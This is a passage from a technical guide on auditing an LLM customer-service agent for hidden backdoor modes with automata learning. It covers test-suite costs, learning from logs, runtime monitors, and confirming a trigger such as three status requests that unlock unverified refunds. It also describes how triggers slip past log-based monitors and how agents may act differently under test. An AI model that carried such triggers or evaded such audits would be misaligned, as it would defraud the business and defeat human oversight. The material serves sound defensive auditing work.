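Suppose the auditor of the refund agent has found the trigger, learned the four-state machine and run the W-method on it with *k* = 2. The suite has 324 tests, or 243 after removing those that repeat others or are the beginnings of others. With 29 runs of each, the total is 7,047 runs. If none of them contradicts the machine, the audit report could truthfully state:

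> In 7,047 runs on a private copy of version 1.4, the agent always behaved as the attached four-state machine predicts. Any difference that appears in at least one in ten runs of a test that should reveal it would have had at least a 95% chance of showing up. This assumes that every state of the agent is within two inputs of a state in the machine, all wordings of an input have the same effect, the resets worked, the runs were independent, the adapter labelled the replies correctly, and the agent did not behave differently because it was being tested.

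The report should list the input symbols and their wordings next to this statement, since the statement covers only those inputs. The report can't truthfully say that the agent has no hidden modes. The statement also concerns only how well the machine describes the agent. The four-state machine contains the path from U2 to V, so an agent can pass this suite and still pay refunds to strangers.

The auditor can support some of these conditions better than others. Reading back the memory and databases shows whether the resets worked, and a sample of transcripts gives an estimate of the labelling errors. Trying more wordings gives some evidence that they are interchangeable. The limit of two inputs is only an assumption, and a trigger of four status requests in a row from a verified customer would violate it.

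If the budget runs out partway through the suite for some *k*, the tests give no guarantee for that *k*. The auditor should therefore complete the suite for *k* = 0, then the one for *k* = 1, and so on. The report can then give the largest *k* for which the agent passed every test, and describe any further tests as a search without a guarantee.

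## What an audit costs and where it stops scaling

An auditor can estimate the bill before sending the first message:

cost = queries × repeats × turns per query × tokens per turn × price per token

A turn is one message from the adapter and the agent's reply to it. Providers charge different prices for the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output), so the auditor works out the last two factors for each kind and adds the results. The time follows from a similar formula:

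time = queries × repeats × (reset time + turns per query × time per turn) ÷ copies of the agent running at once

### A protocol audit at agent prices

De Ruiter and Poll's audit of GnuTLS 3.3.8 took 6,983 queries, 1,370 to build the hypotheses and 5,613 to test them. If auditing an AI agent took as many queries and the auditor ran each one seven times, the audit would require 48,881 runs.

Suppose each run has six turns, the agent's prompt and tool descriptions take up 5,000 tokens, each customer message has 50 tokens and each reply has 150. At every turn, the model reads the prompt, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far. One run therefore uses 33,300 input tokens and 900 output tokens. The table uses autumn 2026 list prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and *Claude Fable 5.2* and from OpenAI.

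| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 48,881 runs | With prompt caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $18,500 | $4,400 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $14,800 | $2,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $7,400 | $1,450 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $3,700 | $880 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $185 | $44 |

With prompt caching, the provider charges much less for text when it can reuse its calculations from an earlier request. The last column applies only if the runs follow each other closely enough for the agent's prompt to stay in the cache.

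The real bill could be several times higher. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply, billed as output, the cost for Claude Sonnet 5.5 with caching rises from $880 to about $3,800. Tool use also adds to the bill, because each turn with a tool call needs at least one more call to the model, and the model has to process the conversation again.

Resets can also cost more than the model. OpenAI charges $0.03 for a 20-minute session in its smallest container, an isolated environment in which an agent can run programs. A fresh container for every run would add about $1,470, many times the cost of GPT-6 Luna. If 5% of the runs also need a person to read the transcript for one minute each, the reading takes 41 hours.

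Anthropic charges half price for batched requests. Its hosted agent service has no batch mode, but auditors who run the agent's software themselves can send the first messages of all the tests as one batch, then the second messages, and so on.

Time may be a tighter limit than money. With ten seconds for a reset and five for each turn, 48,881 runs take almost 23 days on one copy of the agent, while GnuTLS took 45 minutes. Running more copies speeds up the tests, which don't depend on each other's results, but helps less with the learner's queries, because the learner chooses each one after seeing earlier answers. With 20 copies, the audit would take about 37 hours, including 15 for the learner's 1,370 queries.

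### What makes the bill grow

The next table shows how the cost of testing one hypothesis depends on its number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the trigger. It assumes the W-method, one separating sequence, a trigger that leads to a known state, seven repeats and Claude Sonnet 5.5's cached price of about 1.8 cents per run.

| States | Input symbols | Longest trigger covered | Tests | Cost |
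|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3 inputs | 10,000 | $1,270 |
| 20 | 10 | 3 inputs | 20,000 | $2,530 |
| 10 | 20 | 3 inputs | 80,000 | $10,100 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 inputs | 100,000 | $12,700 |
| 10 | 20 | 4 inputs | 1.6 million | $202,000 |

The cost of an audit doubles when the number of states doubles and rises eightfold when the number of symbols doubles. Each additional input in the trigger multiplies the cost by the size of the alphabet. The learner's own queries add little. At the rate Vaandrager and colleagues observed for L#, the learner would need 100 to 400 queries for the first row, at a cost of at most about $50.

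Long conversations cost more per turn because the model processes the whole conversation again at every turn. Without caching, a 100-turn run costs about 40 times as much as a six-turn run, though it has only about 17 times as many turns. A few long runs are still affordable. The eight tests that repeat one symbol 100 times, which would expose the backdoor de Ruiter and Poll describe, would cost about $180 with seven repeats.

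The number of states can be a poor guide to an audit's total cost. At the same 1.8 cents per run, a seven-fold audit would cost $385 for Java's TLS library and $3,400 for RSA BSAFE for C, although both have nine states.

### When the number of states keeps growing

Sometimes the learner keeps adding states because no finite machine describes the system, as with OpenSSL's stored heartbeat requests. McMahon Stone and colleagues found another case in Hostap, a widely used Wi-Fi program that checks a counter in each handshake message. The expected value changes every time the handshake loops. They stopped both StateInspector and the black-box learner after about three and a half hours. The two unfinished machines were equivalent and followed the Wi-Fi standard.

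An agent that counts or quotes its own history can cause the same problem. Suppose customers could repeatedly ask the refund agent "And what did I ask before that?" To predict the answers, a state machine would have to remember every earlier message in order. A question about only the first message would not cause this problem, because it has just a few possible answers.

The agent technically has a finite number of states, because a model can read only a limited amount of text. But Anthropic lists a limit of a million tokens for its newer models, enough for about 5,000 turns of the refund agent, and no learner could work through all the possible histories of that length.

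An auditor can look for unbounded counting by plotting the number of states against the number of queries and checking what distinguishes each new state from the others. If the system counts without limit, each new state tends to look like the previous one with the count one higher. A hidden mode triggered by a count produces a similar chain, but the chain ends at the trigger. The auditor should therefore try some much longer repetitions before concluding that the chain is harmless.

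If only the wording of the replies changes, the adapter can treat "You've asked me four times now" as an ordinary status reply. Otherwise the auditor may have to drop the symbol, as de Ruiter and Poll did with OpenSSL's heartbeats. Dropping a symbol can hide flaws. A heartbeat exposed the flaw in GnuTLS, and the learner could not have found a similar flaw in OpenSSL without heartbeats.

The auditor can also stop learning at a set limit and keep the unfinished machine. It is still useful for finding suspicious paths, but its predictions for longer conversations are guesses.

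### When testing takes nearly all the queries

Testing made up 80% of the queries for GnuTLS 3.3.8 and 98% for BSAFE for C. The clearest example is the Engine Status Manager, a component Océ used in its printers and copiers. Smeenk, Moerman and colleagues learned a machine for it with 3,410 states and 77 inputs (*Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software*, 2015). They had no trouble building hypotheses with LearnLib, but for some of them it couldn't find a counterexample, and none of the existing test methods they tried worked either.

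The researchers then used an algorithm by Lee and Yannakakis that looks for an adaptive distinguishing sequence. Each input in such a sequence depends on the outputs so far, and the outputs together reveal which state the system started in, so one run is enough to identify that state.

Some machines have no such sequence, including the refund agent's four-state machine. The sequence would have to start with *r*, *v* or *s*, and each of these inputs moves at least two states to the same state with the same output, so no later input can reveal which of them the agent started in. When no full sequence exists, the algorithm still produces a partial one that narrows down the possible states. Smeenk and colleagues combined these partial sequences with ordinary separating sequences and needed only three tests on average to check a state.

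Even with this method, learning the controller took around 60 million queries, or about 230 for each arrow in the machine. The researchers then built a model directly from the software and confirmed it was equivalent to the learned one. For an agent, 60 million runs at 1.8 cents each would cost about $1.1 million with no runs repeated, and take 76 years on one copy of the agent.

An auditor can anticipate this failure by recording how many tests it takes to find each counterexample. If the last three took 50, 800 and 15,000 tests, the next may well take more than the budget allows, and a stable hypothesis is then only weak evidence that it matches the agent.

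*Exploiting structure in counterexamples to speed up equivalence checking* (Catshoek, 2021) describes a search that first tries variations on earlier counterexamples and falls back on the W-method if they reveal nothing. In the same amount of time, this found up to 26 times as many states as the W-method alone. The guarantee stays the same if the W-method finishes. But the speedup depends on new counterexamples resembling old ones, and those that reveal a hidden mode may not. The refund agent's first counterexample was *vr*, which gives little reason to try *sssr*.

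### When the alphabet is too large

McMahon Stone and colleagues ran a black-box learner on TLS servers with two alphabets: a core set of eight messages, like de Ruiter and Poll's, and an extended set of 21. They allowed for three extra states and stopped after three days. The learner failed to finish on one of eight servers with the core alphabet and on four of six with the extended one.

Learning GnuTLS 3.3.12 with the core alphabet took 1,353 queries and 21 minutes. With the extended alphabet, the learner had sent about 66,000 queries and had not finished when the three days ran out. This is partly because moving from eight symbols to 21 multiplies the number of tests for three extra states by about 47. The server also gave no reply to many of the new messages, so the learner tried many combinations of inputs that seemed to do nothing. Agents are likely to cause the same problem, because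 they answer many different messages with the same polite refusal.

In this failure, unlike with unbounded state, the number of states stops growing but the testing continues. In a trial on the Wi-Fi program IWD with a larger alphabet, the learner had a hypothesis after three hours and still hadn't finished testing it after eight. The auditor can foresee this by calculating the size of the test suite before running it.

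### When long conversations change the agent

The length of a conversation alone may also change an agent's behaviour. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews experiments in which models followed their instructions less closely as conversations grew, in one case within eight rounds. One suggested explanation is that the original instructions have less influence relative to the growing text of the conversation.

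It is unclear how soon this happens with current agents. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that the eight-round result came from Llama 2, a 2023 model, in conversations with itself. *Agent Drift* (2026), which covers multi-agent systems, warns that newer models may behave differently and that the causes are partly speculative.

Drift can easily look like a hidden mode. Suppose a refund agent with no trigger starts failing to apply the identity rule after about a dozen messages. The agent might then approve a refund request that follows twelve status requests, and the learner would represent this as a chain of states that counts status requests.

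The auditor can check whether the status requests cause the approvals by running conversations of the same length about other things. If these also end in approvals, the status requests are not the cause. The cause could still be a backdoor that counts turns, like those in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*. Those backdoors switched on abruptly at a chosen turn, whereas drift is more likely to be gradual. Thirty runs each at 5, 10, 15 and 20 turns would usually show the difference and cost less than $10 at the cached price for Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the shop, an approval without proof of identity is a fault in either case.

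Keeping every test under eight turns would avoid much of the drift, but also every trigger that needs a longer conversation.

### Ways to cut the cost, and what they miss

Auditors can reduce the number of tests most by testing one family of suspected triggers at a time. If they divide 20 symbols into five groups of four, checking for two extra states takes 320 tests per known state instead of 8,000. But these tests no longer cover triggers that combine symbols from different groups, such as the three-cue chain that Qiu and colleagues planted in shopping agents.

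An auditor can also learn an agent's components separately. If two tools have ten states each, the combined system may have 100, but learning the tools one at a time involves only 20. Learning them separately works well for finding faults inside a tool, but it would miss the refund agent's fault, because the identity and payment tools both work correctly and the mistake is in when the agent pays.

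**Stopping tests early** loses no information if the conversation has ended. For GnuTLS with a larger alphabet, it cut the time from over four hours to 27 minutes. But the end can be hard to detect. McMahon Stone and colleagues found that BSAFE for C stops reading messages after it sends an alert, even though the connection appears open from outside. StateInspector detected this by monitoring the program's calls to the operating system. For an agent, a tester might be able to tell from the platform's logs that a customer has been passed to staff and that messages no longer reach the model. An ordinary refusal doesn't count as the end, because later messages may still be part of a trigger.

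Many tests begin the same way, so **saving the agent's state** avoids repeating their openings. The adapter stores the conversation, memory, files and tool state, then starts several tests from that copy. Suppose a known state is five inputs from the start, the alphabet has ten symbols and the separating sequence has one input. Checking for two extra states requires 1,000 tests from that state. Running each test from the start takes 9,000 turns in total, while branching from saved copies takes 2,115.

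However, all branches from a copy share whatever happened before it was made. If a trigger works in only one run in ten and failed in the saved run, every test that starts from that copy will miss the mode, so seven repeats should use copies from seven separate runs. Prompt caching doesn't have this problem because the model still writes new replies, although caching can change the rounding in the model's calculations.

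**Internal access** can save even more. StateInspector learned GnuTLS 3.3.12 with the extended alphabet in about two hours, using 1,427 queries. The tool assumes that a program keeps its state in the heap, an area of memory. If the state were elsewhere, the tool would treat different states as the same and stop with a warning once their behaviour differed.

An auditor who compares an agent's saved notes and databases similarly assumes that states with matching records are the same. If the refund agent keeps no note of the status requests, U0, U1 and U2 look identical in the database, and merging them would remove the path to the hidden mode.

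### Can anyone query an agent thousands of times?

*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* answered no, and gave the example of an agent that operates a computer through its screen on live systems.

Suppose an agent takes 30 steps per task, each with a 1,500-token screenshot, and its instructions and tool descriptions take up 5,000 tokens. At Claude Sonnet 5.5 prices, one task costs about $1.80, or 32 cents with caching. The yardstick of 48,881 runs would cost $89,000, or $16,000 with caching, even if each run contained only one task. With only one copy running, the audit would take three months. On a live system, the agent might also send real payments or delete real files.

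Simulated tools can bring the cost back towards that of the refund agent. If a program returns "order 4417, shipped" as text, the agent doesn't need 30 screenshots to find the order. A simulated payment tool also moves no money, and the auditor can reset it at once. But the simulation can't reveal faults in the real tools or in how the agent reads the screen, and an agent that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it.

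Using a cheaper model reduces the bill further. GPT-6 Luna, for example, costs a twentieth as much as GPT-6 Sol. However, an agent with a different model is a different system, and it won't have a backdoor that somebody trained into the original model. The cheaper agent is still useful for correcting the adapter, trying out alphabets and finding faults that come from the prompt, tools or memory. The auditor can then give the state machine learned from the cheaper agent to an adaptive learner as a reference model, and spend the remaining budget on the real agent.

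A company can afford a few thousand queries for most agents it can copy, and often tens of thousands. But the auditor has to rely mainly on recorded runs when nobody can copy the agent, or when its behaviour depends on live systems that nobody can simulate well.

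## Learning from recorded runs instead

Passive learning builds a state machine from recorded runs, without sending the agent any inputs. Most researchers who published state machines of LLM agents in 2026 used this method because agent platforms usually already log every message and tool call.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a state machine of an LLM agent that an algorithm such as L* or L# learned by making its own queries. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) came close in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*. They used active queries to learn probabilistic state machines from GPT-2 while restricting which words it could produce, but GPT-2 is a language model without tools or memory. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) covers whole agents, but it mines a graph of an agent's workflows from conversations.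 It then replays the user's side along routes in the graph to test the conditions that should hold before each step. For now, the evidence on what an agent's state machine looks like comes mainly from logs.

### Merging by the last step

The simplest method is the one that Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, applied to twelve public collections of agent runs. It has four steps:

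1. Turn each message into an activity symbol. If the message calls a tool, the symbol is normally the tool's name. If no such rule applies, the symbol combines the writer and the type of content, such as "user: text".
2. Arrange the runs in a prefix tree, in which runs that begin alike share a path and branch off where they differ.
3. Merge all points in the tree that have the same last symbol. In the run "search, edit, search, execute", the two points after "search" become one state, which creates a loop between searching and editing.
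4. Delete every arrow that occurred only once in all the logs, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The collections contain between 184 and 8,337 runs of agents that write code, browse the web, operate computers and phones, or serve customers. The resulting machines have 7 to 43 states because the method always produces one state per symbol plus a starting state, and the alphabets had 6 to 42 symbols. The small number of states therefore doesn't show that the agents are simple.

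Cho and colleagues tested the machines by replaying runs they had kept out of the learning. They measured replay fitness, the share of a run's symbols that a machine can follow before it lacks an arrow for the next one. The average was at least 0.997 on every collection. The machines also rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of real runs with their steps shuffled, so they capture something about which steps can follow which.

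The researchers then used the machines to predict which runs would fail at their task. They gave a classifier figures for each run, such as how often the agent visited each state, how many errors occurred there and how unusual its steps were. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier scored between 0.70 and 0.94 on the nine collections where this test made sense, including 0.89 on one whose runs are labelled safe or unsafe.

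This is useful for finding agents that get stuck, but most of the labels record only whether the agent completed its task. The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained to upload credentials also completed their tasks, so their runs would be labelled successes.

Three of the collections contain runs of four LLMs on the same customer service tasks. A single machine built from all four LLMs' runs replayed each LLM's runs with a fitness of 1.000, but this is a weak test because the machine includes the arrows from all four. A fairer test, building a machine from one LLM's runs and replaying another's, gave average fitness values between 0.96 and 0.99. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the order of steps more than the LLM does. This matters for comparing models that share a set-up, and it also means that an LLM with a backdoor could produce much the same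 machine as one without.

### Why the last step is not enough

A state that depends only on the last symbol cannot represent a mode that something set off several steps earlier. The refund agent shows this even with a better alphabet than Cho and colleagues' rules would give it. Their rules would typically turn every customer message into "user: text", whereas here each kind of message and each kind of reply has its own symbol. Suppose the logs contain many conversations of these two ordinary kinds:

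- *r*, refused, *v*, verified, *r*, approved
- *s*, status, *s*, status, *r*, refused

In the learned machine, every refund request leads to the same state, which has one arrow to "refused" and one to "approved". The machine does not connect the approval with the proof of identity.

If an attacker uses the trigger, the run is *s*, status, *s*, status, *s*, status, *r*, approved. Each pair of neighbouring symbols in this run also occurs in one of the ordinary conversations, so the machine replays the attack with perfect fitness, even though the auditor collected the logs before anyone had used the trigger. If the logs did include the attack, the machine would put the normal and the triggered approval in the same state.

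Combining each message with its reply into one symbol, such as "*r*/approved", doesn't solve the problem. A verified customer who asks for the status just before asking for a refund produces the same last two symbols as the attacker.

Cho and colleagues acknowledge that an abnormal run can pass if every pair of neighbouring steps in it is familiar. When they deleted a single step from customer service runs, the machines rejected only 61% to 80% of them. A run in which an agent skips an identity check is much like one of these altered runs.

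Remembering more steps would help, but average measures can hide the benefit. On one collection of coding runs, the average uncertainty about the next symbol was 2.16 bits with no context, 1.06 bits given the last symbol, 0.80 given the last two and 0.79 given the last three. The third step lowered the average by only 0.01 bits, but a hidden mode that appears in one conversation in 10,000 would barely affect this average, however serious it was.

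The fourth step of the method is also a poor fit for an audit. If a trigger caused an unfamiliar transition once in the logs, the method would usually delete that transition as a digression.

### Alergia: separating states by their futures

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used a different algorithm, Alergia, in ATLAS. Like the previous method, Alergia starts from a prefix tree, but it also counts how many runs took each branch. It merges two points only if the runs continued similarly enough from both. L# compares its frontier with the known states in a similar way, but Alergia can't send a separating sequence, so it depends on what the recorded users did next.

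Suppose *n*₁ runs reached one point and *n*₂ reached another, and a certain next step followed in *f*₁ and *f*₂ of them. Alergia treats the points as different states if

|*f*₁/*n*₁ − *f*₂/*n*₂| > √(½ ln(2/ε)) · (1/√*n*₁ + 1/√*n*₂)

The right-hand side allows for chance differences and shrinks as the number of runs grows. A smaller ε makes Alergia merge more. If the next steps agree, it compares the steps after those, and so on.

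Alergia can therefore represent the refund agent's hidden mode, given enough examples. Suppose 10,000 logged conversations reach a second status request, and some of them continue to a third. After each of these requests, one customer in five asks for a refund next. The agent always refuses after two status requests and always approves after three, so the share of conversations that continue with an approved refund is 0% after two requests and 20% after three.

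With ε = 0.05, Alergia needs at least 54 conversations with the third status request to tell the two points apart by this step. With fewer, it may merge them, and the approvals then look like rare random variation in how the agent treats strangers.

An auditor can do better by separating what the customer does from how the agent reacts. IOAlergia, a version of the algorithm for systems with inputs and outputs, compares only the agent's responses to the same input. In this example, the agent approves 0% of refund requests at one point and 100% at the other, so two refund requests after the trigger are enough to tell the two points apart.

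RPNI, an older algorithm for deterministic systems, would work for an agent that always gave the same answers to the same inputs. It rejects any merge of states that would give one input two different outputs, so it fails on logs in which the same inputs lead to different answers, as they often do with LLMs.

Von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, tested learning from scarce data on a simulated car alarm with a fault. When the car was locked but open, the alarm failed to register a closing door 10% of the time. From 200 random runs of 10 to 20 inputs, IOAlergia learned a machine that lacked one state. Two improved versions made only one mistake, which was to merge the faulty armed state with the working one. A method that treats rare contradictions as noise learned a perfect model of an alarm without the fault, so, like a majority vote, it removed the behaviour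 that an auditor would want to find.

### What ATLAS showed about an agent's strategy

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues studied an agent for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The agent tried to gain administrator rights on 12 deliberately vulnerable Linux machines. It had 20 runs on each, with up to 20 turns per run. An LLM translated the runs into symbols, and Alergia then learned one Markov chain for each Linux machine. A Markov chain is a state machine whose arrows have probabilities.

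In the example the researchers discuss most, the agent usually began by gathering information, and all the recorded paths eventually succeeded. After the agent discovered the decisive weakness, it exploited it immediately in only 30% of cases and explored further in the other 70%. The model also showed that the agent often wrote a malformed command after looking up one kind of information. A reader could notice each of these events in a single log, but not how often they happened or what usually came before them.

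Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used the models to suggest one action at a time to a smaller LLM, which then succeeded in 23 of 60 runs, up from 1 in 60.

Some of the learned models were too large to read easily, so the researchers simplified them. They reduced one from 57 states to 7 by keeping only the shortest paths to success, and another from 41 to 7 by keeping the most likely arrows and merging loops. This makes a strategy easier to explain, but an auditor should look for rare paths before simplifying a model, since the simplification may delete them.

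Twenty runs are also very few for finding a hidden mode. If ten runs pass through each of two points with the same label, Alergia with ε = 0.05 can tell the points apart by their next step only if the frequency of some next step differs between them by more than 86 percentage points.

### Triggers that are missing from the logs

No passive method can find a trigger that never occurred in the recorded runs. If a trigger occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that *N* independent runs contain it at least once is

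1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 triggers the refund agent's hidden mode and the shop has 5,000 logs. The chance that at least one log contains the trigger is about 39%, and the shop would need almost 30,000 logs to raise it to 95%. The fraction *p* should include only conversations in which the customer asks for a refund after the three status requests, because the status requests alone look normal.

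Cho and colleagues give a similar formula for the number of runs needed to see every arrow of their machine. For a coding agent with 51 arrows, 693 runs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing them all if each arrow appears in at least 1% of runs. If the rarest arrow appears in only one run in 10,000, it takes about 69,000 runs. The auditor can't determine the rarest arrow's frequency from the logs, because an arrow that never appeared might be rare or might not exist.

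If an attacker chose a random string as the trigger, *p* is practically zero until the attack. Active learning would almost certainly miss it too, but it can find a trigger made of ordinary messages even if no customer has ever sent them in that order.

### Where logs still help an audit

**Drafting the alphabet**, for example with ATLAS, is the easiest use. In one of their collections, Cho and colleagues grouped the coding agents' 175 commands into seven categories. They found that the choice of symbols made little difference to replay fitness. This doesn't show that coarse symbols are safe for an audit, because the machines would replay runs just as well if the symbols hid a trigger.

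**The auditor can also use logs in active learning** by entering recorded conversations in L#'s tree before sending the first query. If one of them contains *sssr* and an approval, there is no need to search for that counterexample. The recordings have to come from the same version of the agent and begin from the same clean state as the learner's queries.

It is unclear how many queries this would save. Von Berg and Aichernig list combinations of active and passive learning as future work. Kruger and colleagues showed that a learner with correct prior knowledge can tell some states apart without queries, but that knowledge was about errors in conventional software.

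**After the audit, a learned machine can monitor the agent in use.** The monitor follows each live conversation through the machine and raises an alarm if the agent does something the machine doesn't predict. This takes almost no computing power. Cho and colleagues replayed runs through their machines in at most 0.015 milliseconds each. For the refund agent, a monitor based on the intended two-state machine would flag an approval after *sss*, which a monitor that checks only the last symbol would miss.

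Published results for such monitors can be misleading. Cho and colleagues built one that flagged failing coding runs about a third of the way through, on average, and 86% of the runs it flagged did fail. But 84% of all runs in that collection failed, so flagging every run would have been right almost as often.

The method in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* is better suited to catching skipped steps. It merges 2 to 10 successful runs into one graph and finds the states that every path to the goal passes through. A new run fails if one of these states is missing or out of order. In a small test with an agent that operates a code editor, three example runs were enough to classify 25 others correctly as passing or failing. If all the example refunds came after proof of identity, this method would flag the refund agent's triggered approval because the "verified" step is missing.

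The method permits extra steps between the required ones, since harmless details such as loading screens vary between runs. An agent that verified the customer, paid the refund and also sent the customer's data to an attacker would still pass the check. The monitor also needs a list of forbidden actions, or a state machine that predicts every tool call, to catch that.

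## Reading the machine and confirming a hidden mode

A learned state machine can be hard to check by eye, even for experts. Fiterău-Broştean, Jonsson and colleagues (2023), in *Automata-Based Automated Detection of State Machine Bugs in Protocol Implementations*, re-examined machines learned from ten server versions for DTLS, a relative of TLS. Earlier researchers had inspected these machines by hand and reported 22 flaws. An automatic check found all 22 and seven more. Two of the seven were of a kind the earlier researchers had spotted in another server.

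### Four ways to look for trouble

An auditor can check an output that requires permission by deleting every arrow that is supposed to grant the permission and seeing whether the output is still reachable. In the refund agent's four-state machine, the auditor deletes the arrows for *v*. The inputs *sss* still lead to V, where the agent approves refunds, so the check reveals the trigger.

Another check is to look for states that serve no intended purpose. The designers planned two states and the machine has four, so U1 and U2 are extra. The sequences that distinguish them from U0, *ssr* and *sr*, both end in an approval for someone who never proved their identity.

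Maehren and colleagues ran a list of correct handshakes through each machine and marked the arrows these used as the normal flow. They then flagged every arrow that left this flow without ending the session, and every arrow that returned to it. The returning arrows are more worrying because they may let an attacker complete a handshake after an irregular step.

For the refund agent, the list of normal conversations might be *vr*, *rvr* and *svr*, which pass through U0, U1 and V. The check then flags one departure, from U1 to U2, and three returns from U2. Two of the returns are harmless and the third is the faulty arrow to V. It is safer to keep the normal conversations short. If the auditor added *sssvr*, in which a customer asks for the status three times, proves their identity and gets a refund, every reply would be correct, but the conversation would use the faulty arrow and the check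 would treat that arrow as normal.

Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues checked each learned machine against bug automata. A bug automaton is a small state machine that reads the messages sent in both directions and reaches a "bug" state if they show a particular fault. One of theirs describes a server that asks for the client's certificate and then completes the handshake without receiving one. A program combines the automaton with the learned machine to find the paths that reach the bug state, then tries them on the real system, shortest first. The refund agent's two-state rule from black-box checking already works as a bug automaton, and the shortest path to its bug state is again *sssr*.

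This method reports a fault only after reproducing it on the real system, so an inaccurate model wastes time but causes no false reports. The machines learned from an OpenSSL client during the first day contained two bugs that a day of testing could not reproduce. The machine from the second day no longer had them.

The adapter can also cause a reproduction to fail. On a server called Scandium, one predicted bug did not appear because the adapter's last message contained the wrong hash. When the researchers changed what the adapter hashed, the invalid handshake succeeded. Someone auditing an agent should therefore read the transcripts of failed attempts before dismissing a prediction.

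Faults are faster to confirm when they are described narrowly. Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues used 16 specific automata to confirm seven bugs in a Scandium client with seven test sequences, in under 30 seconds. When they used one general automaton for any deviation from the allowed order of messages, confirming the same bugs took 26,965 sequences and half a day. However, Maehren and colleagues point out that a catalogue of known bugs can miss new kinds. An auditor could use narrow rules for the forbidden actions and then check for deviations from the normal flow that those rules miss.

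### Why agents are harder to diagnose

No standard lists the states an agent should have, and a good agent has many that nobody planned. For example, it may stop recommending a product the customer has rejected, or pass a customer to staff after the third complaint.

Some of these legitimate states look just like a trigger. Suppose the shop locks customers out after three failed attempts to prove their identity. The learned machine then contains a chain of states that counts to three, like the chain from U0 to V. The auditor can tell the lock-out and the trigger apart only by their effects, since the lock-out removes a permission and the trigger grants one.

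To sort the states, the auditor can look up the sequence that separates each one from its neighbours and note which output differs. The auditor can then start with differences in payments, access to private data and commands, and leave differences in tone until last. This doesn't help if the harm is in something the output symbols don't record, such as the quality of the code an agent writes.

Even a path that breaks a rule may be intended. One SSH server, Dropbear, lets clients log in without first requesting the login service, and its lead developer told Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues that this was deliberate. A shop might want its agent to refund lost parcels without an identity check. The auditor has to ask the designers what they intended, and should do so before the audit, because a strange result is easy to explain away afterwards.

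The rules also need to reset at the right time. Several of the DTLS automata return to their initial state when a handshake restarts, to avoid false alarms. For an agent that keeps its memory between sessions, the refund rule should return to "not proved" at the start of each session. Otherwise it would not flag an agent that relies on somebody's proof of identity from yesterday to pay a refund today.

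### Comparing the agent with a reference

Comparing the learned machine with a second one can make up for some of the missing specification. Comparing it with the machine of an earlier version of the agent shows what an update changed. Using the same agent on the base model, without the company's own training, shows what that training changed. Using another model with the same prompt and tools shows which behaviour depends on the LLM.

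To find an input sequence on which two machines differ, a program explores them side by side:

1. It starts with the pair of initial states.
2. For each input, it compares the two outputs. If they differ, the inputs so far are the answer.
3. If they agree, it notes the pair of next states, unless it has already seen that pair.
4. It continues with the oldest pair it hasn't explored, and stops when none are left.

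Because the program explores the pairs in order of distance from the start, the first difference it finds has the shortest input sequence. If the reference is the intended two-state refund agent, the first pair is (U0, U). Repeating the input *s* leads to (U1, U), (U2, U) and then (V, U), and the two machines give the same output each time. From (V, U), the learned machine outputs "approved" for a refund request and the reference outputs "refused", so the shortest sequence that distinguishes them is *sssr*. The program visits five pairs and sends no messages. Two machines with 100 states each have at most 10,000 pairs, which a computer can explore almost instantly.

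The auditor should then run the sequence on both agents, because either machine may be wrong. The two machines may also differ in many ways, most of them harmless. Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues describe an earlier tool for 4G phone software, DIKEUE, that groups similar differences and limits the number from each group.

Even large collections of machines can be compared. Janssen (2021), in *Fingerprinting TLS Implementations Using Model Learning*, learned machines from more than 200 versions of two TLS libraries and computed short input sequences that identify which machine a server matches. Such sequences would also work for the regular check for a replaced model, though they would miss a new version with the same machine as the old one.

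Comparing two agents does not reveal faults they share. If the refund trigger is in the shop's own code, it will remain when the auditor swaps the LLM. The reference model may also have the same backdoor. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector that measures how well a small draft model predicts a larger model's replies, on the assumption that the draft will predict triggered replies poorly. The signal can shrink or reverse if the draft has learned the same trigger and response.

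Coarse symbols, such as the tool names that Cho and colleagues used, can make different models look the same. If a comparison finds no difference, the auditor can rerun the tests with more detailed outputs, such as a payment's recipient and amount. This requires no new queries if the adapter saved the full tool calls.

### Confirming a suspected trigger

Once a machine, a rule or a comparison has produced a suspicious sequence, the auditor has to find out what causes the behaviour. Suppose the suspicious sequence for the refund agent was *srsssr*, which ended in an approval.

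1. **Replay** the sequence about 30 times on freshly reset copies of the agent.
2. **Reword** every message, using wordings that did not occur during learning.
3. **Shorten** the sequence by removing one message at a time, and keep each removal that leaves the approval in place. The first *s* and the first *r* turn out to be unnecessary, which leaves *sssr*. Removing any one of the three remaining status requests leads to a refusal.
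4. **Replace** each remaining status request with a refund request. The agent refuses at the end of *rssr*, *srsr* and *ssrr*, so all three requests matter. The auditor then changes the circumstances one at a time, including the customer, the order, the date and the saved memory.
5. **Run controls**, such as three questions about opening hours followed by a refund request, and *sssr* on a reference agent.
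6. **Correct for the number of comparisons** made before this sequence stood out.

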